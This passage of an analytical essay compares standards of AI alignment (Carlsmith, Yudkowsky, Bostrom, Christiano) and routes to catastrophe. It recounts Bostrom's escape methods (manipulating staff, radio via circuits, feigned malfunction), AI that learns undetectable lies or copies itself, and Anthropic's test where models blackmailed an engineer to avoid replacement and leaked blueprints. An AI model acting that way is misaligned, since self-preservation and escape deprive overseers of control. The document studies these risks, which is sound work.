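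In the new essay, Carlsmith keeps the practical standard that an AI has to behave safely on the dangerous inputs it will actually receive, not on arbitrary ones. But he tolerates other failures more than he did in 2021. He allows that a system might cheat on tasks or seek unauthorized resources on safe inputs without attempting a takeover, although he leaves open which flaws lead to which kinds of behavior. The models that avoided a shutdown script to finish their math problems were responding to safe inputs in this sense, and their behavior matters mainly as evidence about what more capable systems might do.

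Testing, on the other hand, becomes much harder. Nobody can safely test how a system responds to a dangerous input, because a failed test could itself be the catastrophe. Developers have to train and test the system on safe inputs, and it then has to respond correctly to dangerous ones the first time it receives them. Carlsmith calls this "generalization without room for mistakes". The testing calculation above assumed that the tests were just like the inputs in deployment. Safe tests leave out the dangerous inputs, so even 30 billion clean tests would not, on their own, bound the system's failure rate on those inputs.

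Carlsmith doesn't think this makes the problem hopeless. He says in the talk that he can be confident his friend Bob wouldn't shoot him, even though Bob has never had the chance. He also points out that the first human moon landing succeeded, after many partial tests.

Carlsmith's essay gives a more detailed analogy, in which developers train an AI never to press a button that would give it more computing power, although pressing it would help with many of its tasks. The AI has never met a fan of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. To find out whether it will press the button when it meets one, the developers can leave fans of several other teams out of its training and then see how it behaves with them. If it doesn't press the button, and it isn't trying to mislead anyone, there is no special reason to expect it to behave differently with Dolphins fans.

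Carlsmith acknowledges a weakness in the analogy. A real chance to take power may differ from anything developers can safely rehearse, in a way that Dolphins fans don't differ from Jets fans. An AI that is trying to mislead its developers is a further problem, since it may be behaving well on safe inputs in order to reach the dangerous ones. He considers ruling this out the hardest part of the task.

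In a footnote, Carlsmith extends "input" to the AI's entire situation, including its history and the options available to it. The same text prompt can therefore be safe when people are watching closely enough to block a takeover attempt and dangerous when they aren't. The distinction between safe and dangerous inputs also need not match the one between testing and deployment, since a training environment may be dangerous if the system could escape from it, and a closely supervised deployment may be entirely safe.

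Counting only dangerous inputs can make the estimated risk much lower. Suppose that only 1,000 of the 100 million inputs in the earlier illustration are dangerous, and that the system has a one-in-ten-million chance of going rogue on each. The chance that it ever does so is then about 0.01%, compared with a near certainty of going rogue on at least one of the 100 million if all of them count. People who confine an AI to a few narrow tasks may be able to keep the number of dangerous inputs low, or avoid them entirely. But Carlsmith notes that this becomes harder as they want to use it for more tasks, especially ones with a large effect on the world. Greater capability also makes more inputs dangerous. For example, a superintelligence that was good enough at manipulation might be dangerous to talk to at any length.

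Judging each system by its own inputs also limits how much its designers have to get right in advance. Carlsmith thinks it is misleading to imagine, as discussions of AI risk often do, a "seed" AI whose motivations must stay safe while it turns itself into something vastly more powerful. If the AI would have to escape from the laboratory to improve itself in this way, then escaping is the rogue behavior to prevent, and it is the weaker, initial system that has to reject it. People may still choose to build more powerful systems with AI's help. Each generation would then have to behave well on the dangerous inputs it receives and help make the next one safe, and designers would have to get this right the first time with every new generation.

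Carlsmith applies the same reasoning to values in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), where he argues that AIs with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely "on the inputs that matter". He is responding in part to the more pessimistic argument in Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Carlsmith agrees that alien motivations would be a problem in a system that pursued long-term goals extremely hard, and that even minor flaws in human-like motivations might be. But he doesn't think developers need to build such a system. He is less worried than Yudkowsky and Soares, particularly about AIs of intermediate capability, which he thinks human researchers are most directly responsible for making safe.

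## The case for requiring good behavior on every possible input

The practical standard is useful only if someone can predict which inputs a system will receive, or keep away those that would make it behave badly. Several writers who shaped the debate about AI risk doubt that anyone could do this with a system much more capable than its builders. They want a stronger standard, though they propose different ones.

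### Yudkowsky's omnipotence test

In *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (2016), Yudkowsky asks developers to imagine that their AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome just by choosing it. The AI passes if they should expect it to remain aligned, avoid catastrophe or fail safely even then. If they predict that it might act destructively, they should treat this as a bug, however unlikely the AI is ever to have such power.

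He uses a rocket as an analogy. Suppose NASA found that an alignment of four planets would crash the rocket's code and blow up its engines. Even if no such alignment was due for a hundred years, the engineers would conclude that the program had a major bug and was handling some general case wrongly.

Yudkowsky also uses the test to expose hidden assumptions. Suppose programmers plan to watch for unexpected gains in an AI's power and press a pause button if they see one. Their plan assumes that every gain will be slow enough for them to react. He would have the AI itself detect the gain and pause until someone approved it. Similarly, he prefers a list of the plans an AI may use to a list of those it may not, because if the AI suddenly gains many new options, the first list doesn't permit any of them.

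The test is less demanding than its name suggests. Yudkowsky accepts that an AI suddenly given unlimited power might be unable to use it optimally, or even safely. But he thinks it should be possible for the AI to notice that something strange has happened and suspend itself. A grid controller that did this would pass, even if its only goals concerned electricity.

By the same reasoning, Yudkowsky counts it as a bug if an AI searches for a way around a security measure, even if the developers strongly expect the search to find nothing. Suppose neither of two grid controllers has ever locked out its operators. The first has never considered it, while the second checks every night whether it could and so far has always found that it couldn't. The two might be judged the same under the practical standard, but Yudkowsky would reject the second, because its safety depends on the operators having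 thought of everything it might think of.

Good behavior on every possible input would be hard to achieve. If instrumental convergence holds, an AI that searches thoroughly for ways to do almost any job will by default also notice the advantages of not being switched off. Developers would have to prevent that part of the search without impairing the rest.

Yudkowsky has no objection to physical precautions as a second line of defense. Developers might design an AI that doesn't want unapproved contact with the outside world, and also put its hardware in a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio signals. But he wants them to design the AI as if the cage will fail.

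The rocket analogy supports two conclusions. The first is that a failure in a far-fetched case is evidence of failures in more likely ones. Supporters of the practical standard can accept this, since they also worry about undiscovered bad inputs. The second, that the far-fetched failure is unacceptable in itself, is harder to defend. If NASA's engineers fully understood the fault and could show that it occurred only when those four planets lined up, they could reasonably launch next week. The analogy is persuasive mainly because engineers are seldom that sure, and people who train neural networks have even less reason to be.

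### Bostrom's argument from escape

In the talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom (2015) argues that attempts to confine a superintelligence will fail. People could run it in a sealed software environment, but human hackers find bugs all the time. They could disconnect it from the network, but hackers get past that by tricking employees. The AI might also produce radio waves by manipulating its own circuits, or pretend to malfunction and then manipulate the programmers who come to inspect it. Bostrom concludes that "sooner or later, it will out", so it must be safe even after it escapes because it shares our values. Its values have to match ours in every new situation it might meet in the indefinite future, as well as in the familiar ones where people can check.

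In Carlsmith's terms, Bostrom denies that anyone can restrict a superintelligence's inputs for long. If Bostrom is right, the practical and full standards are nearly the same for such a system. An AI that operates unconfined in the world indefinitely will meet an enormous variety of situations, including some it creates, and its designers can't safely ignore any large class of them.

An AI can be safe after an escape without sharing our values, for example if it switches itself off. Bostrom still wants it to share them, because a powerful optimizer could cause disaster by pursuing an incomplete goal. A weak AI with the goal of making people smile does something amusing, but a superintelligent one might take control of the world and stick electrodes into people's facial muscles. He infers that a powerful optimizer's goal has to include everything we care about. This is plausible for a system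 that pursues a single goal as hard as it can, but people disagree about whether developers need to build one.

Bostrom calls writing out human values in code "beyond hopeless". He instead suggests building an AI that learns what we value and then either pursues those values or does what it predicts we would approve of. The second option doesn't strictly require the AI to share our values.

### Two meanings of "intent alignment"

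Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, defines alignment strictly. He calls an agent "impact aligned" if it takes no actions that we would judge to be bad, problematic, dangerous or catastrophic, and "intent aligned" if the optimal policy for its "behavioral objective" is impact aligned. The behavioral objective is, roughly, the goal that someone would infer if they could observe the agent's behavior without limit. The optimal policy is how the agent would behave if it pursued that goal perfectly.

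Bostrom's smile-seeking AI, for example, is impact aligned while it is weak, because it tells jokes and harms nobody. But it isn't intent aligned, because the most effective way to produce smiles involves the electrodes. Hubinger's idealization still seems milder than Yudkowsky's, because it removes the agent's mistakes without also giving the agent the power to bring about whatever outcome it chooses.

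An agent can also be intent aligned and still cause a disaster. One reviewer of Hubinger's post gives the example of an AI researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous AI. Hubinger separately defines "capability robustness" as performing well on one's behavioral objective even in unfamiliar situations. He holds that an agent that is both intent aligned and capability robust will be impact aligned. The reviewer can't see how the misguided researcher lacks capability robustness.

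Christiano uses "intent alignment" to mean that an AI is trying to do what a person wants it to do, a definition that needs no idealized agent. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he described a stereotypical bad case in which an AI wants there to be a lot of paperclips in the long run, while humanity wants human flourishing.

In Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), an AI buys apples for someone because it mistakenly thinks they want apples. Christiano calls the behavior aligned because the AI was trying to do what the person wanted, whatever that was. Philosophers call this the *de dicto* reading. An AI that simply wanted to buy apples would serve an apple-lover perfectly, but it would keep buying apples after the person's tastes changed.

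Christiano deliberately leaves errors, even moral and psychological ones, out of his definition. He thinks many of the problems a broader definition would include are much less urgent and will probably take very different techniques to solve. Carlsmith considers intent alignment a promising route to full alignment, but it would lead there only if the AI met a further requirement, which is to keep trying to do what the person wanted on every input. An AI might be trying to help on Monday and then stop because of a strange message on Tuesday.

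### Present abilities, any abilities and shared values

People may require a system to behave well on all inputs with its current abilities, to behave well however capable it becomes, or to share its designers' values. A system can meet any one of these standards and fail another, though people often treat them as one.

| Standard | A system that meets it | Another standard it fails |
|---|---|---|
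| Good behavior on all inputs, at present capability | A joke-telling machine that can do nothing else, whatever its inputs | Good behavior at any capability: a much more capable version would use electrodes |
| Good behavior at any capability | A grid controller that suspends itself whenever it gains unapproved power | Shared values: it cares only about electricity |
| Shared values | An AI that shares its designers' values now, but would lose them after reading a certain message | Good behavior on all inputs |

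Carlsmith's full alignment is the first of these, and it concerns the system with the capabilities it actually has. The joke-telling machine isn't fully aligned if some input would make it more capable and so lead it to misbehave. If no input would do that, Carlsmith treats the effect of later upgrades as a separate problem, though one that should worry anyone planning to upgrade the machine.

Full alignment doesn't make a system harmless. Carlsmith gives the example of Bob, a paperclip maximizer that builds a second one called Fred. Fred is fully aligned with Bob as long as Fred keeps trying to maximize paperclips on every physics-compatible input. On some of those inputs, trying to maximize paperclips will minimize them or kill Bob, but Fred still counts as fully aligned because the fault isn't in its objectives. Fred's alignment with Bob also doesn't make Fred safe for humans, since two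 AIs that agree about turning the world into paperclips are at least as dangerous to humans as one.

### Carlsmith's replies

Carlsmith doubts that "an arbitrarily capable version" of a given agent is well defined. He is skeptical that there is a single "omnipotent Joe", let alone a single omnipotent version of his mother's dog. What an all-powerful dog would do presumably depends on how it came to understand its new options. He would rather ask how a system would behave after a particular process of improvement, such as a certain type of retraining. A utility can investigate that question before upgrading its grid controller.

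This is a good objection to defining alignment by what an omnipotent version of a system would do, since there may be no fact about what it would do. It is a weaker objection to using the omnipotence test as a rule of thumb for engineers. They can see that several plausible omnipotent versions of their system would be dangerous without knowing which is the correct one, and Yudkowsky's advice to make the system pause applies to all of them.

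Carlsmith also argues that a house-cleaning robot or a financial manager doesn't need to know its user's preferences about politics or romantic partners, much less share them. That is a fair point against requiring every AI system to share its user's values, but Bostrom was talking about an escaped superintelligence, which is a much harder case.

In his 2025 essay *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, revised from notes he posted in 2024, Carlsmith counts the problem as solved if people build superintelligent agents, become able to safely use their main beneficial capabilities, and avoid a "loss of control", in which rogue AIs end up as the dominant actors on the planet. By "superintelligent" he means vastly better than human experts at almost every cognitive task, which is well short of the most powerful AI possible. He complains that vaguer conceptions of alignment include the idea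 that an aligned superintelligence must be trustworthy with "effectively arbitrary amounts of power".

He considers several stricter standards but doesn't adopt them. "Safety at all scales" would require people to be able to scale up safely to the most powerful agents that could ever exist. He thinks humans should get help with this from the first safe superintelligences rather than try to work it all out now. If those AIs tried their hardest and couldn't find a safe way to go further, humans wouldn't have found one either. "Permanent safety" would require security from loss of control forever, which he sees as trying to control the future too much.

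"Complete alignment", the standard closest to what Bostrom asks for, requires AIs that fully share the values we would endorse after ideal reflection. Carlsmith traces its appeal to a story in which nobody can contain or correct a superintelligence, so it optimizes for its long-term goals to an extreme, and any flaw in those goals ruins the future. He doubts several parts of this story. He thinks people may be able to limit the AI's options, restrain how it pursues its goals with rules such as not lying, or keep the ability to correct it or shut it down. He is also unsure that human values are so fragile that only an exact copy would do.

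Much of this disagreement depends on how much power the first superintelligences will have. If one could easily take over the world, it would have nearly arbitrary power even if nobody meant to give it any, so a safety standard that assumed it had less power would not protect anyone. If people and other AIs can keep it in check, it only needs to be safe with the options it actually has.

Carlsmith can't treat each system entirely in isolation, because on his own account each generation has to help keep the next one safe. He also concedes that solving the problem in his sense isn't enough to prevent a loss of control, since one developer might succeed when another's rogue AI was already loose.

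He had already granted in 2021 that it is a red flag if a system would seize power in some possible circumstance. How alarming this is must depend on the circumstance. A grid controller that would lock out its operators whenever they fell asleep is far more worrying than one that would lock them out only after a sequence of events nobody could bring about.

### A test case: models that blackmail

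Both sides can use the experiment in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). The researchers put 16 leading models from several developers into fictional companies, according to highlights reposted in beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*. The models had harmless business goals, and they could send emails without approval and read sensitive information. The researchers then gave them one of two reasons to turn against the company. Either the company was about to replace the model with an updated version, or the company's new direction conflicted with the model's assigned goal.

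The best-known scenario involves blackmail. In a post also titled *Agentic Misalignment*, Willison quotes an earlier version of it from the system card for Claude 4, the safety report that accompanied the model. In that version, Claude Opus 4 read emails implying that an engineer would soon take it offline and replace it, and that this engineer was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

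Models from every developer behaved harmfully in at least some cases when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. VentureBeat reported blackmail rates of 65% to 96% for leading models facing both a goal conflict and replacement. Some models also leaked defense blueprints, and in extreme scenarios some took actions that could have killed someone.

Anthropic cautioned that the models "consistently chose harm over failure" when the researchers had deliberately left them no other way to achieve their goals. The models preferred ethical options when these were available. As of 2025, Anthropic knew of no real deployment in which a model had behaved like this.

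Blackmailing an engineer to avoid replacement looks like misaligned power-seeking in Carlsmith's sense, if the model believed the situation was real. It also looks like a failure of intent alignment in Christiano's sense, since a model that threatens someone to prevent a replacement it knows the company wants isn't trying to do what the company wants. These models therefore appear to behave badly on some inputs, so they don't appear to be fully PS-aligned. The experiment provides much less evidence about practical PS-alignment, because the researchers chose the inputs.

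The headline rates reveal little about practical alignment, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one in every 100 million inputs puts a model in a situation like this, and it then attempts blackmail 96% of the time. Over 100 million independent inputs, the chance of at least one attempt is about 62%. Lowering the blackmail rate to 65% reduces that chance only to about 48%, while making the situation a hundred times rarer reduces it to about 1%.

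Someone who shares Yudkowsky's outlook would read the study as a warning. To such a reader, the contrived emails, like the four planets, expose a general flaw, which is that these models will harm people when nothing else works. Parts of the scenario are also ordinary. Companies often replace models with newer versions and change direction, and many employees' inboxes contain something embarrassing. It is unusual for all of this to occur together and leave the model no acceptable alternative, but a person who wanted to cause trouble could arrange it deliberately.

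A defender of the practical standard can reply that the researchers searched for bad inputs and found some, as they would with almost any system or person. The models' preference for ethical options suggests that the harmful behavior occurs only in a narrow set of situations. The lack of known cases in deployment is weak evidence for this, because few companies in 2025 gave a model free use of their email, and a company might not notice quiet misconduct.

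These rates are for models from 2025 and may not hold for later ones. If a newer model never blackmailed anyone in these scenarios, the two sides could still disagree about whether it had become unwilling to harm people or had only learned to behave well in a famous test. To find out, researchers would need new scenarios that the developer hadn't trained on and that the model couldn't recognize as tests.

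Other evidence would bear more directly on the dispute. Developers could search records of real use and count how often a model faced replacement or a conflict of goals while having some means of harming people. Researchers could also gradually change the blackmail scenario into a normal working day. The practical reading would gain support if the harmful behavior disappeared as soon as the model had one decent alternative. If the behavior persisted in fairly ordinary situations, the contrived scenario would have been a good warning.

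Neither method could safely test how a system would respond to a real chance to take over. They also wouldn't answer Yudkowsky's question about searching. A model that never generates blackmail as an option may send exactly the same emails as one that evaluates and rejects it every time, so researchers would have to find out what computation produced the emails.

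## Why the argument singles out power-seeking, and who finds that too narrow

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that seek power, such as a model that tries to stop people from correcting it by blackmailing an engineer who plans to replace it. The argument leaves out systems that cause harm in other ways, such as a grid controller that cuts off a town's electricity. Several researchers think this focus omits some likely routes to catastrophe.

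### Passive and adversarial harm

A system that has flawed objectives but doesn't seek power can do harm only with the power it already has, which limits the damage. If people try to take that power away, it won't resist. Carlsmith therefore finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice, contain and correct the fault before it threatened humanity's future.

He compares this kind of harm to a nuclear accident. He calls the damage "passive" because contamination, though hard to clean up or contain, isn't *trying* to spread or to avoid the cleanup. A capable system that seeks power for the wrong ends would be an adversary, and might be better at planning than the people trying to stop it. Pathogens and computer viruses are closer to such a system because they are optimized to spread, but they can't think about what their opponents will do next.

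An adversary makes every stage of correction harder. A system that can predict which attempts people will detect may avoid them, so people may see fewer incidents as systems improve and wrongly conclude that they have solved the problem. If developers penalize a system for lying, it may learn to tell only the lies they can't catch. The harm can also grow. A laboratory that notices a system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet can shut the system down, but if it has already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers, it may be impossible to remove.

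The argument depends on people having time to act. A government might let an AI system launch missiles whenever it detects an attack, and a faulty sensor might report one. The system isn't seeking power and would obey an order to stop, but the order would come too late. The harm it can do is limited by the power it already has, but with missiles that harm could still be enormous.

### Why "catastrophic" is not the test

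Carlsmith focuses on power-seeking rather than asking only whether AI systems will behave catastrophically. He finds the second question both too broad and too narrow, so he keeps it only as a fallback.

Catastrophic behavior is too broad a category because not all of it scales the way power-seeking does. If the software running a chemical plant caused an explosion that killed thousands of people, that would be a catastrophe, but it wouldn't give the software control of a second plant. Carlsmith adds that it isn't clear why catastrophic behavior would imply power-seeking, so evidence that AI systems will cause disasters wouldn't by itself show that people will lose control of them.

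Considering only high-impact behavior is too narrow because an attempt to gain power may do little damage on its own. A system that lies to its testers hasn't hurt anyone yet, even if the lie persuades them to deploy it. The damage may also come from many systems, each taking a little power. Carlsmith thinks their uncoordinated misbehavior could add up to a catastrophe that no single system or decision caused. The important question is whether humans as a group lose power. He points out that chimpanzees have very little say in how the world is run, even though no one person or institution rules it.

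The argument can therefore apply to more than a single rogue machine, even with its focus on power-seeking. But it requires that some systems seek power, and his critics describe disasters that could happen even if none did.

### Many people and many systems

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, classify research by how many people delegate tasks to how many AI systems. In "single/single delegation", one person or organization relies on one system. In "multi/multi delegation", many people with different interests rely on many systems. Critch and Krueger question whether it is enough to focus on the single/single case.

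Their risk scenarios include misaligned systems and what they call "hazardous social conditions", such as unsafe development races, economic displacement of humans and human enfeeblement. None of these conditions requires a system to seek power. People could lose important skills, for example, even if every machine they relied on did what its owner wanted.

Two rival armies can illustrate the multi/multi problem. Each has an AI system that recommends responses to the other side's movements, and each system does just what its commanders ask. Because one army reacts faster, the other shortens its human review, and then the first does the same. They may end up in a war neither side wanted, even though neither AI system sought power.

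Carlsmith says his report concerns getting AI to do what some designer or group of designers intends, which covers the single/single and multi/single cases. He disagrees with Critch's view that multi/multi delegation should be the focus. If people solved the single/single problem, he would feel "substantially better about the situation", but he doesn't argue the point further.

One argument for his view is that people could ask trustworthy systems for advice. The commanders could find out whether shorter reviews were likely to start a war, and perhaps use their systems to negotiate and monitor an agreement. This would be better than false reassurance from a system whose goals favored war. But the commanders might carry on despite an accurate warning, because each army would be worse off if it slowed down alone.

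Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, made a related criticism. He thought that Carlsmith should focus more on what a successful outcome would require, and that focusing on how a catastrophe might happen had led Carlsmith to give too little weight to problems involving many actors.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 developers can build a dangerous system, and each has an independent 95% chance of being careful enough. The chance that all 20 are careful enough is only about 36%.

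This criticism applies even if harm comes only through power-seeking, since a careless developer may be the one who releases a power-seeking system. Carlsmith discusses that possibility, and also notes that developers who spend less on safety may improve their systems faster, so the least cautious people may end up with the most powerful systems. He and Lifland differ mainly over how much weight to give this.

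Lifland put the risk covered by Carlsmith's argument at 30%, and the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI at roughly 35 to 40%. The gap is a rough measure of how much risk he thought lay outside the argument. Carlsmith gives no comparable figure for all AI risk. His estimate leaves out scenarios that don't center on misaligned power-seeking, such as those in which AI empowers the wrong people or another kind of misalignment causes the catastrophe. He suggests adding a percentage point or two, but only for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit all six premises. So neither his original 5% nor his later figure of more than 10% is an estimate of the total risk from AI.

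### Getting what people can measure

Christiano describes a different kind of failure in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning works best on goals that people can measure over short periods. A campaign can discover by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether electing Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants. Christiano expects better machine learning to widen this gap, so that measurable goals increasingly determine what happens.

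People try to manage the problem by choosing proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what they care about. A police force might use AI to reduce complaints and get more people to report feeling safer. Eventually the easiest way to improve those numbers is to hide failures and suppress complaints. Better measurements and new restrictions can help for a while. But as society grows more complicated, people need automated systems to design these corrections too, and they have to judge those systems by measurable proxies as well.

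In the scenario Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", reformers eventually face what he describes as "the collective optimization of millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals". A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong, partly because they do get richer for a time.

Early in this scenario, no single system has to seek power in Carlsmith's sense. Software might learn by trial and error that a longer complaint form brings in fewer complaints, without representing complaints as a form of oversight. Later in the scenario this is less clear, because Christiano expects automated corporations to capture regulators and automated law enforcement to coerce citizens. These would be cases of misaligned power-seeking if strategically aware systems planned them and their designers hadn't intended them.

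Christiano's second scenario clearly fits Carlsmith's definition. In it, some AI systems seek influence and behave well to get it, until a war, cyberattack or natural disaster leaves people unable to recover from widespread failures. Christiano sees no clear line between a system whose proxy has broken down completely and one that was never pursuing the proxy.

He presents both scenarios as the main problems if people fail to solve intent alignment, whereas Critch and Krueger's point is that success with individual systems might not be enough. His first scenario challenges Carlsmith's claim about correction, because society as a whole can resist being fixed even though none of the software is trying to resist.

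### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that small, steady improvements in AI could permanently disempower humanity without a sudden takeover.

Their argument begins with why economies, cultures and states serve people at all. People control them explicitly, such as by voting and choosing what to buy. These institutions also need people to function, which tends to keep them in line with human preferences even when nobody deliberately steers them. A government that depends on workers' taxes, for instance, has a reason to keep the workers healthy and reasonably content. If AI replaces human labor and thinking, that reason weakens. The explicit controls can weaken too, since people who no longer earn wages may have little to spend. An existing parallel is the rentier state, which depends less on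 its citizens because it lives on income such as oil revenue.

In the purest version of this story, no system seeks power. Every company replaces its employees with AI that does what management wants, and every replacement is legal and profitable. Premises 3 and 4 could both be false in this world, yet humanity could still end up without power, as in premise 5. The philosopher Ben Levinstein, another reviewer of Carlsmith's report, had asked for more attention to the possibility that people would give AI systems power voluntarily.

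This scenario is consistent with Carlsmith's claim that power-seeking is the most salient route to existential catastrophe "from unintended AI behavior", because the AI systems in it behave as intended. It is a counterexample only to the stronger claim that humanity would be safe if no AI sought power. Someone could still call it an alignment failure, but only if "aligned" means something like doing what humanity would want after careful reflection, rather than what designers want.

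*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) gives several reasons to worry less about such scenarios, and includes a guess that they are ten times less likely than a catastrophe caused by misalignment or extreme concentration of power. Handing decisions to aligned AI might even be good, since humans are often selfish and incompetent, and better advice could increase their effective control. People may also be able to respond to gradual problems as they appear, whereas an AI takeover may not become obvious until it is too late to respond. This point is very close to Carlsmith's reason for focusing on power-seeking.

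The starting assumptions are also open to some doubt. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI progress stalled, or governments stopped it after seeing early harm, people would have more time to adapt.

People may lose the means to respond later. A strike can force a government to back down only while someone needs the strikers' work. Early on, workers still have this leverage but less reason to use it, because the losses are small and the benefits of AI are obvious. Later they have more reason to act but are less able to. Giving everyone shares in the AI economy, or taxing it and distributing the proceeds, might solve part of the problem, but these arrangements last only as long as someone with power has a reason to enforce them.

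### Would people switch it off?

Carlsmith's claim that people could correct a system that doesn't resist is plausible, but whether they will do so depends on who benefits from the system and how much they have come to rely on it.

A freight company might use an AI that saves it $50 million a year by sending heavy trucks through residential streets. If the noise and accidents cost residents $80 million and the company paid them $10 million in compensation, turning the system off would leave the company and residents together $30 million better off. But the company would lose $40 million, so it would leave the system on, even though the AI would stop as soon as anyone there told it to.

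A court or regulator could step in, but this is harder once people depend on the software. After ten years, the company may have no human dispatchers left, and supermarkets may rely on its deliveries. Shutting the software down immediately could then leave shops without food, so a judge might reasonably give the company another year, and perhaps another after that. Carlsmith would call the software power-seeking if it worked to make people rely on it, but in this example they rely on it because it is useful.

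His own comparison with climate change supports the critics here. He uses it to argue that people may fail to act on clear warnings about power-seeking AI. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and a consensus began to form in the 1980s, but the problem remains unsolved even though carbon dioxide can't hide or resist removal. People have been slow to correct the problem, largely because those who emit carbon dioxide don't suffer most of the harm.

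But people can give up a useful technology. Carlsmith observes that after several nuclear accidents, countries such as the United States cut back on nuclear power so much that the reduction may have done more harm than good. Societies have also refrained from cloning humans, mainly for ethical reasons. However, these societies had other sources of electricity, and their economies did not depend on cloning. An AI system that ran most of a country's hospitals or factories would be much harder to do without.

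Carlsmith notes that harm from AI could be more immediate and easier to trace than harm from emissions, which would make it easier to correct. That is likely for a blackout or a theft, but much less likely for the slow changes that Christiano and Kulveit describe, where each step may look like ordinary economic progress.

Adversarial systems are still more dangerous than passive ones. A regulator already dealing with the freight company's lawyers would be in a far worse position if the software were also hacking the regulator's computers. The two kinds of risk can also reinforce each other. In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, the original version of the 2025 paper, one of its authors acknowledged that the paper said little about the connection with AI takeover, and thought gradual disempowerment would make a takeover more likely. Carlsmith's report gives a reason to agree,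 since he expects a misaligned system to find automated factories, laboratories and weapons much easier to control than ones that need human workers. If people had already automated all of these to save money, a power-seeking system would have far fewer people to persuade or overcome.

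## The objection that the definitions assume what has to be shown

The worry about power-seeking depends on a prediction that a capable system with flawed objectives will, by default, try to gain or keep power. Carlsmith bases this prediction on instrumental convergence. Some critics suspect that his definitions already assume part of the conclusion, and others accept the definitions but deny that the prediction follows.

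### What the hypothesis predicts

Carlsmith states instrumental convergence as a conditional about APS systems. If such a system is not fully aligned, and "some of its misaligned behavior" comes from using its strategic awareness to plan toward problematic objectives, then it is reasonable to expect, "in general and by default", that the system is also "less-than-fully PS-aligned".

The hypothesis is weaker than it may sound. "Some" misaligned behavior is enough, so it covers an APS grid controller that deliberately cuts off town B in one kind of storm and is otherwise faultless. "In general" allows for exceptions, and "by default" suggests what to expect if nobody tries to prevent it, though developers presumably will. The conclusion is also modest, since a system falls short of full PS-alignment if it would seek power on a single physics-compatible input, even one that never occurs.

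The hypothesis implies that B, the set of bad inputs used earlier, isn't empty. Premises 3 and 4 depend on whether B overlaps with R, the set of inputs the system receives. The hypothesis could be right about 95 of 100 grid controllers with flawed objectives, but 90 of those 95 might seek power only if somebody gave them the passwords to every power station in the country. If nobody ever does, at most five of the 100 are practically PS-misaligned, and the hypothesis gives premise 3 little support.

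Carlsmith has since accepted much of this criticism. In a comment on his 2024 essay about when AI systems would seek power, he agreed that instrumental convergence was among the weakest parts of his report, though he still thought the hypothesis was reasonable. He said that showing that systems would seek power on the inputs they actually receive requires assessing how well people could control the systems' objectives, capabilities and circumstances. He described his report as more a catalogue of challenges on that question than a direct argument. He didn't think any very clean argument applied to systems that couldn't take over easily and in many different ways.

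### What the definitions already contain

Carlsmith believes the hypothesis mainly because he thinks power is extremely useful for achieving objectives, which he calls true "almost by definition". Since he defines power as whatever tends to help many agents achieve many goals, this claim could hardly be false. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) quotes the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's complaint that such definitions make the thesis easy to establish and, for the same reason, uninteresting.

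The objection only slightly weakens Carlsmith's argument, because he also makes the empirical claim that money, energy, computing power and social influence are useful for a very wide range of objectives. Anyone can check that claim without a definition of power, and it seems true.

Carlsmith's definitions of agentic planning and strategic awareness are more of a problem. He wants them to support the prediction that a system will seek power by default if it would be planning toward a problematic objective in some situation, if seeking power there would promote that objective, and if its model of the world lets it recognize this. He admits that he tried to define the two terms so that such predictions would hold. He made a similar point to Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed the report in 2021, in a reply published in Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*. Strategically aware planners,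 he wrote, are "by (intentional) definition in a position to notice and respond to instrumental incentives".

The argument isn't strictly circular, because defining a type of system doesn't bring any into existence. But the definitions do shift the burden of proof to premises 1 and 2, which now have to mean that people will be able to build, and want to build, systems that reliably act on what they know about the uses of power. That is a stronger claim than that people will build systems that make plans and understand the world. A reader might accept the first two premises while imagining a very good research assistant, when premise 3 requires a system that notices and uses every advantage. Carlsmith warns that people could switch between weaker and stronger versions of these concepts in this way, and lists this among the most likely ways his abstractions could mislead.

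Carlsmith also sketches a version of the argument that avoids the concepts, and credits it to Christiano. Suppose a grid controller keeps town A supplied through storms, equipment failures and fuel shortages. We might expect it to keep town A supplied in new situations too. If the operators are about to remove it, and locking them out would keep the power on in town A, we should expect it to lock them out. This prediction doesn't depend on whether the controller plans, but it does depend on which behavior carries over to the new situation. If the developers trained the controller to supply town A without visibly resisting the operators, it might carry over that restraint as well. Carlsmith agrees that the case for expecting power-seeking is then weaker.

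### Useful does not mean pursued

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers on the subject often run together:

1. *Goal Realization*: some things, such as power, would make an agent more likely to achieve its goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
2. *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
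3. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

The first claim doesn't imply the second, because agents have more than one goal. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The second claim doesn't imply the third either. Most people want a salary, few would rob a bank to get rich, and hardly any try to rule the world.

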